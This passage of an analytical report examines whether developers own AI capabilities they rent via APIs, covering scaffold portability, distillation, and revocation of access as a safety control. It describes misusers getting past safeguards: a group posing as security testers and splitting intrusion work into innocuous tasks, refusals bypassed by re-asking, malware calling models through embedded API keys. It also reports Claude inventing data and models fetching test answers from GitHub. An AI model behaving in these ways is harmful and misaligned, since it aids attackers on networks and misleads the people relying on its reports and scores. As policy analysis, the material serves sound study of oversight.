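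Model developers can reduce the problem by training a model in many scaffolds. DeepSeek did this, and its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) concludes that the model works well across them. Liu and Han's results mostly agree. On the 445 ordinary tasks, the model's scores with their three scaffolds were within about three points of one another. On the hardest 45, however, it solved 27 in both runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent.

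### What adaptation takes

A scaffold built for one model usually needs adapting when it is moved to another. When Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 a transferred scaffold, its score fell from 28.1% to 24.7%, then rose to 33.3% after one round of automatic adaptation. *ExpHarness* (2026) reports that transferred scaffolds mostly did worse than those trained for the model using them.

Automatic adaptation has become quick. In *Reinforcement Building*, it took 190 practice attempts and 85 minutes of work by Claude Opus 5.5 to build a strong scaffold for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. Gemma gained 32.2 points when Opus improved its scaffold, 26.7 when Muse-Glimmer-30B did, and only 6.5 when Gemma did the work itself. A developer who has just lost access to Claude may therefore have lost the best tool for replacing it, and would benefit from adapting a spare scaffold beforehand.

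People adapt scaffolds more slowly. At Tursio, the first move to a new model took a couple of months, but Tripathi and colleagues report that a set of test questions and a written guide cut the time to a couple of weeks. Programmers and optimising models both need test cases to tell whether a change has helped, but these can easily be overlooked in a list of assets because customers don't use them.

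### How much ability distillation transfers

A developer can also prepare by distilling a stronger model into weights it holds. This works best on narrow subjects with definite answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs.

| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME) | Broader mathematics (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
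|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of its teacher's ability on all three tests. The smallest scored 86% as high as the teacher on MATH but barely a third as high on AIME, so a developer who tested it only on MATH, the easier test, would badly overestimate its ability. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not ten, if the student has to be good at many things.

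Student models do worse outside the subjects they trained on. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on the trained tasks but fell about three points below its own starting level on others. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student of the same size succeeded about half as often as its teacher on unfamiliar tasks. A student that matches its teacher's score may still differ in ways the test doesn't measure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that it might, for example, use tools differently or answer when its teacher would have admitted uncertainty.

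Coding agents are hard to distill. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a teacher that scored 51.2% produced a student that scored 31.1%, while a cheaper teacher produced one that scored 31.7%. A developer also can't simply train on all its old logs. *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that training an already tuned student on a teacher's transcripts, failures included, made the student worse. A developer with test results could at least remove the failures first. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on transcripts from a single scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another.

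Providers also hide closed models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part of the output for distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a student model's score on a mathematics test fell from 68.4% to 31.4% after training on answers without the reasoning. Training with the reasoning included gave a score of 67.8%, so in this case distillation brought no improvement even with the reasoning available.

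*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A small Llama model's score on simple mathematics problems rose from under 1% to 52–55% after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On harder problems it reached only 12–16%, and training on plain questions and answers had already brought it to 11%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

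Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts would forbid much of this anyway. A developer who wants a model it can keep is better off starting from an open-weight teacher. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

That may reduce quality less than one might expect. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits the *SWE-growth* result. He also thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because it is only the start of a long process, and the model must then learn from its own trial and error. A six-person firm could probably train a model to sort bug reports this way, but it could not train a replacement for Opus 5.5.

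### Rented, portable or held

The contracts support describing an API-based capability as rented. So does the login-page repair, where the model makes the decisions and the scaffold scores zero without it. But the developer's skill never belonged to the provider, and the developer can still use it if it finds another model in time. The rental description fits best where no good substitute exists. On the 45 hardest coding tasks, the developer who fell back to Qwen lost more than half of its successes. Products built on Sora 2, for which OpenAI named no replacement, were in a similar position.

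On another view, a developer owns a capability to the extent that it can move that capability to a substitute. This explains why Cursor could respond calmly to OpenAI's notice when Windsurf could not respond that way to Anthropic's. It also matches the formula, since a small loss means the capability is portable. The weakness of this view is that portability depends on others. If every substitute is also a closed API, the developer depends on several providers instead of one, and a government could give them all the same order.

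A portability score can also overstate the developer's own contribution. The 79.3% score after the move came from mini-SWE-agent, which is free, and Qwen, which anyone can download. The developer contributes only the margin by which its scaffold beats a free one on the same model. Wang and colleagues' adapted scaffold for DeepSeek V3.2 beat the basic scaffold by 5.2 points. METR's comparison suggests that the margin is near zero for many products built on the strongest models.

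A developer who holds a model's weights doesn't need permission to use it, but some would call even this *partial ownership*, because weights need hardware to run and become outdated. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At four bits each, the parameters alone would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. Few small firms own machines with that much memory, and those that rent them depend on a provider again, though they can take their copy of the weights to another one.

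A model the developer holds will fix the same login page next year as it does today, but it will fall behind newer models. That matters to a firm whose customers compare products and hardly at all to one with a fixed job to do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. On one test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months. If those lags persist, a developer who loses the best closed model could expect an open one of similar general ability within months. Part of the loss in the formula is then a delay, if the developer's customers will wait.

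### A test the developer can run

These arguments suggest a working definition. A developer owns a capability to the extent that it can restore it, in the time its customers will wait, without the supplier's help or permission. A developer can test this while it still has access:

1. Choose a set of real tasks and the lowest success rate that customers would accept, then record P(S,M).
2. Block every route to the supplier, including resellers and any tools that use its models in the background.
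3. Change only the model name, and record the score for the first day.
4. Adapt the scaffold for a fixed time, such as two weeks, and record P(S′,M′).
5. Run a free scaffold on the same substitute, to see how much of that score is the developer's own work.
6. Repeat the last three steps with a model whose weights the developer holds, on machines it could really get.

The task set must be large. Liu and Han calculate that a set of 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while a set of 445 detects a 5-point difference four times out of five. The agent must also be unable to look up the answers. In early runs, before Liu and Han cut off internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

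Suppose the six-person firm runs the test, its agent performs like OpenCode, and its customers will accept a success rate as low as 75% on ordinary bugs. The firm has been using Opus 5.5 and can run Qwen3.8-27B on a rented machine. On the first day after access ends, the agent scores 70.1% with Qwen, which is too low for customers. After two weeks of work it scores 79.3%, which is high enough. By this test, the firm owns its ability to make ordinary repairs, such as fixing the login page, provided that customers wait the two weeks or the firm has done the work in advance.

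When a developer loses access and switches to Qwen, success on hard repairs falls from 84% to 39%. To keep offering those repairs, the developer would need a stronger substitute, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 60% of the hardest tasks in OpenCode.

The fifth step shows that the firm's own scaffold contributed nothing to its 79.3%, because the firm got that score by switching to mini-SWE-agent. A competitor could have the same agent running the same day, but would still lack the firm's collection of old bugs, its customers, and its knowledge of their code. If the firm used those bugs to build a scaffold that beat mini-SWE-agent on the same model, it would keep that advantage on its next model, as long as the gain came from fixing problems that the next model shares.

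## Whether revocable access limits the spread of AI capability

Supporters of closed APIs count revocation as a safety feature because a developer that catches someone misusing its model can cut off their access. How much safety this provides depends on what the misuser can keep or replace. A six-person firm that is cut off from a model loses little if it can rebuild its agent on another one within two weeks. A group that uses a closed model to break into computer networks may be able to do the same, in which case revocation protects its targets only briefly.

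### The argument for keeping models behind an API

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a trained model as both information and a tool. A developer can share the model file, or keep the file and let people use the model under controls. Shevlane calls the second option structured access. Some controls govern who may use the model and for what. Others stop users from retraining the model to remove its limits, or from training a copy on its answers.

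Sharing only part of the information rarely works as a compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't generate text or found substitute code online and had a working model. A developer that shares information also can't take it back or control who passes it on. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users who break the rules and withdraw an ability that proves harmful.

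O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, turned this idea into a plan for emergencies. Tests before release miss some dangers, and users may later find ways to get more out of a model, for instance by connecting it to tools. The developer can then respond in five ways:

- restrict particular users, by blocking some or admitting only an approved list
- limit how often people can use the model
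- filter or remove particular abilities
- forbid particular uses
- shut the model down

Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 saw filters, an approved list and a shutdown within a single month.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise describes the loss of control after a release of weights as permanent. The developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when they asked again a few times.

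A developer can therefore correct a mistaken API release but not a mistaken release of weights, which is a good reason to start with an API when a model's dangers are uncertain. But being able to correct a release doesn't show how much the correction achieves against someone who has already used the model.

### What has to go right

Revocation keeps a dangerous capability from a misuser only if five conditions hold:

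1. **The provider detects the misuse.** Until it does, the misuser is as well off as someone who holds the weights.
2. **The provider identifies the user.** If it links only one of a group's ten accounts to the misuse, the other nine keep working. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify than paying customers.
3. **The cut-off holds.** It fails if the user comes back with a new account or a stolen key, or through a reseller.
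4. **No adequate substitute exists.** A substitute only has to be good enough for the user's purpose, which may be well below the level of the best closed model.
5. **The user has taken little away.** A distilled model, a new skill or a stolen database stays with the user after the account closes.

A provider cuts off a group only if detection, identification and enforcement all succeed, so their success rates multiply. Suppose a provider detects 70% of the groups that misuse its model, finds every account of 80% of those, and keeps half of those from returning. It has cut off 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28% of the groups, though none of the three rates is very low on its own. Any group in that 28% that has a substitute or finished work keeps at least some of the capability.

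Shutting the model down for everyone removes the need to detect or identify anyone. But every honest customer also loses access, and misusers can still switch to substitutes or use work they have already finished.

### Ten days of bans

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims where appropriate.

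Anthropic detected the misuse only after the group had got inside some networks. Members of the group had told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and they had split the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity was sustained, so a smaller or slower one might have escaped notice. Anthropic didn't publish when the campaign began, so the ten days are only the known part of the time the group had.

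An AI agent can do a lot of work in ten days. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. Even at the slow end of both ranges, one copy of Claude working without a break could do both jobs 24 times in ten days. The group can't have operated at full strength for the whole period, because it was losing accounts throughout.

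Anthropic already refused customers in China and had just barred Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but neither rule kept the group out. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it could not tell whether the group carried on with another company's model. The group still had its own scaffold and its open-source security tools. Switching would probably have made the group less capable, because open-weight models released that year trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months on AISI's cyber tests. Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the group had to check its work, and a weaker model might have needed more checking.

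Revoking the group's access to Claude had the least effect on what the group had already taken. Claude had documented each intrusion in text files, and the evidence suggests that the group had handed its continuing access to victims' networks to other teams. Banning accounts doesn't remove intruders from those networks. Anthropic's warnings probably helped the organisations the group had already entered more than its bans did, though the bans may have protected some of the other targets.

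Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. A list of disrupted operations can't show what share of all misuse the company catches.

### Malicious software with a key inside

Some newer malware carries prompts and an API key instead of the ready-made instructions in ordinary malware, and uses a model to write its commands once it is running on the victim's computer. Researchers at SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, think this makes it fragile, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. If the provider cancels the key, every copy that depends on it loses the ability to get new commands. Defenders can seldom disable a malicious program on all infected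 machines at once.

How well this works depends on whose model the program calls. Google described three examples:

| Program | Model | Who can cut it off? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Google's Gemini | Google | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, open-weight, through Hugging Face's API | The hosting service | Russian state-backed hackers used it against Ukraine |
| PromptLock | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, open-weight | No model developer | Proof of concept |

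PromptFlux is the easiest to stop because it uses Gemini, which Google makes, runs and issues the keys for. Google revoked the program's access, according to Particle.news' *Google Reports AI-Powered Malware in the Wild That Morphs Mid-Attack*.

PromptSteal was the first program Google saw querying a model during a live operation. Hugging Face could cancel PromptSteal's keys, but the hackers behind it could then run the same Qwen model on their own server. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that they also used stolen keys. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off its rightful owner and may reveal nothing about the thief. Dongaonkar explains in *AI Meets Ransomware* that PromptLock avoids key cancellation altogether by using software for running open-weight models.

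An API key inside a program helps defenders find it. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that SentinelLABS researchers, in a year-long search of VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose makers had left a key inside by mistake, which gives thieves plenty of keys to steal. The researchers also found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest malicious program of this kind, but no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. It relied on an interface that OpenAI later deprecated. A routine shutdown of an interface could disable such a program, just as it disables a neglected product.

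These programs date from 2025 or earlier, and most were experiments, so they are weak evidence of what a careful attacker would build now. Such an attacker can avoid cancelled keys by choosing an open-weight model, and may not need a very good one. PromptSteal asked for one-line Windows commands, which a 32-billion-parameter model can write. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence group contrasted open-weight models with Gemini, which Google controls, and said his team was closely watching PromptSteal's reliance on an open-weight model.

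### How far open-weight models trail

Other tasks need a model near the frontier. For these, revoking access can withhold the capability only until an open-weight model catches up. Researchers usually estimate how long that takes by finding the closed model that an open one matches on their tests and counting the months between the two releases.

AISI did this for hacking skills. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with American models on general ability and hacking. CAISI had earlier made the same comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index.

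| Estimate (2026) | Open-weight model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch on CAISI's evaluation, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, on a June release | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, on a June release | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
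| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. This is probably because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. If so, the longer estimates are a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

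AISI's figure of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate doesn't suggest further narrowing, but the two methods differ too much for the estimates to show a trend. AISI also cautioned that its result was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

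By July they hadn't matched it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the best closed models. On 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, while the best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a small company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

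### How long a cut-off can last

Let G be the gap in months, and A the number of months between the closed model's release and the cut-off. If D is the time that the misuser then goes without the capability,

D ≤ G − A

With a gap of 6.5 months between closed and open-weight models, a provider that bans a group two months after releasing a model can deny it that level of ability for at most 4.5 months. The June order against Fable 5 came three days after the release, so the government could have denied the model's most advanced abilities for nearly the whole gap. But the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already do the flaw-finding tasks that prompted the order, so the gap for those tasks was zero.

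G depends on the task. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but in October Epoch AI reported that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

G also depends on who the misuser is. An intelligence service can run the largest open models as soon as the weights appear. Someone with a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model, and these reach a given level of capability up to a year after the frontier does, according to an August 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. A misuser with resources between these two can rent machines. Cost is a weaker barrier. In AISI's simulated attacks, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

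A handful of companies determine the gap between open-weight and closed models when they decide whether and when to publish weights. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, revocation by American providers would become more effective even if those providers changed nothing.

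None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, but that doesn't show how useful the answers are.

A delay of a few months can still be useful. AISI regards the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This is a better argument for API control than the hope of containing a capability permanently. The same argument counts against the June order, which cost cyberdefenders two weeks of preparation with Mythos 5. Defenders with an open-weight model don't risk losing access in this way. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to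 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Responses outside the United States

Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026), published the day after the suspension, described it as a "wake-up call". France's advisory council on AI and digital technology feared another "kill switch" and called for a response, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). The debate in Europe was about controlling its own infrastructure and keeping its researchers.

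Leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France, discussed a different remedy, under which countries with the status of "trusted partners" could get round the American block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). This would make allies' access to American models safer but leave them dependent on it, whereas the French debate was about reducing that dependence. Both remedies were proposals, and they became much less urgent when the United States lifted the order less than two weeks after the summit discussion.

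Companies and governments that wanted a substitute soon had better ones to choose from. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after that. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less, and buyers could run it on their own systems. But training such models takes longer than the time between the order and either release, so neither model can have been a response to the suspension.

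Evidence that customers moved because of the order is much weaker. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the two months to late August a breakout period for open models. They attributed this to the models' quality, writing that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. Because these better models arrived in the same weeks as the order, a rise in use wouldn't show that the order caused it. A fair test would compare customers abroad with American ones. Both groups lost Fable 5 and gained the same alternatives, but customers abroad had more reason to fear another order. If they moved to open-weight or domestic models faster, the suspension probably contributed. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the claim that the suspension drove customers away is plausible but unproven.

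### Whether revocation speeds the spread

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that countries which see the United States limit access have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. Companies could react similarly. Each sudden cut-off makes closed models look riskier, so some customers move to open-weight ones. Their money and engineering effort help improve those models, which narrows the gap with closed models for everyone, including attackers. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues warned of a milder version, in which a shutdown could send customers to competitors and leave cautious developers behind less cautious ones.

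Even a small effect of this kind would matter. The June order kept Fable 5 from misusers for at most 18 days. If the reaction to the order brings the next dangerous capability into open weights 18 days sooner, that gain is lost. Any lasting reduction in the gap between closed and open models would also bring later capabilities into open weights sooner.

The effect is probably weakest in China. Anthropic had already excluded Chinese-owned companies, and Chinese developers were building and publishing strong models long before June, so one more order gave them little new reason to do so. American allies had relied on access and now had reason to doubt it. They can't build a frontier model quickly, so in the short run their doubts would mostly increase demand for existing open-weight models.

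Revocation need not drive honest customers away if it is narrow and follows known rules. When Anthropic banned the intrusion group's accounts, it gave those customers no reason to leave. O'Brien and colleagues recommend restricting particular users or abilities, keeping service for approved customers whose work affects safety, preparing fallbacks, and stating in contracts which corrections the developer may make. *Fable's Return and Fallout* asks governments for a predictable process with known standards. Predictable rules don't have to give attackers advance warning, because a provider can publish the grounds for a cut-off without announcing when one is coming.

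A group that hides well will escape narrow revocation but not a general shutdown. Narrow revocation still seems better for most misuse, because a general shutdown harms every customer and works only until a substitute arrives. A general shutdown makes more sense when a capability could do enormous harm within days and no available substitute offers it.

Predictable rules reassure governments less, because governments worry about who can cut them off. Shevlane expected the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied that regulators or independent bodies could set the rules, and that releasing weights gives each user freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. That reply is fair within one country, but in June 2026 the regulator was American, and a French ministry had no more say in its decision than in Anthropic's. A trusted-partner agreement with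 published criteria would address this concern better than a more precise filter.

Oversight also focuses more on models whose providers can revoke access. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far. If reviews delay or restrict only closed models, they give customers another reason to choose open weights.

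### Counting API users in a forecast

A diffusion forecast estimates how many groups will have a given capability by a given date. It goes wrong if it counts every API user as a holder, because a provider can remove an API user's capability in seconds. Leaving API users out is also a mistake, because the group that used Claude in 2025 caused harm without holding the weights.

How much an API user should count depends on how long the harmful project takes. Suppose a provider has a 30% chance each month of detecting a misuser and cutting it off for good. The chance that a project lasting T months finishes before a cut-off is

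(1 − 0.3)^T

If a user misusing an API has a 30% chance of losing access each month, the chance of keeping it is 70% for one month and about 12% for six. For a quick intrusion, a forecaster should count nearly everyone who can get an account. For a project that needs months of access, an API user should count as only a small fraction of someone who holds the capability permanently, until an open-weight model reaches the same level. After that, a cut-off only interrupts the work. The 30% is invented, and nobody outside the providers can estimate the true rate well, because undetected misuse leaves no public record. A forecaster should therefore try a wide range of rates.

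It also helps to report current access and lasting possession separately. In a hypothetical example, a closed model gains a capability in January, an open-weight model matches it in July, and a version for home computers follows a year after the first release.

| Number of groups | January | July | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to use the capability | 200 | 230 | 5,000 |
| Able to keep it if every API provider cut them off | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

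A forecast that gave only the upper row would show the capability spreading little between January and July. The lower row shows that by July, 50 groups have the capability in a form that no provider can revoke. A group that has distilled part of the capability into its own model also belongs in the lower row, but only for the tasks that its model can do.
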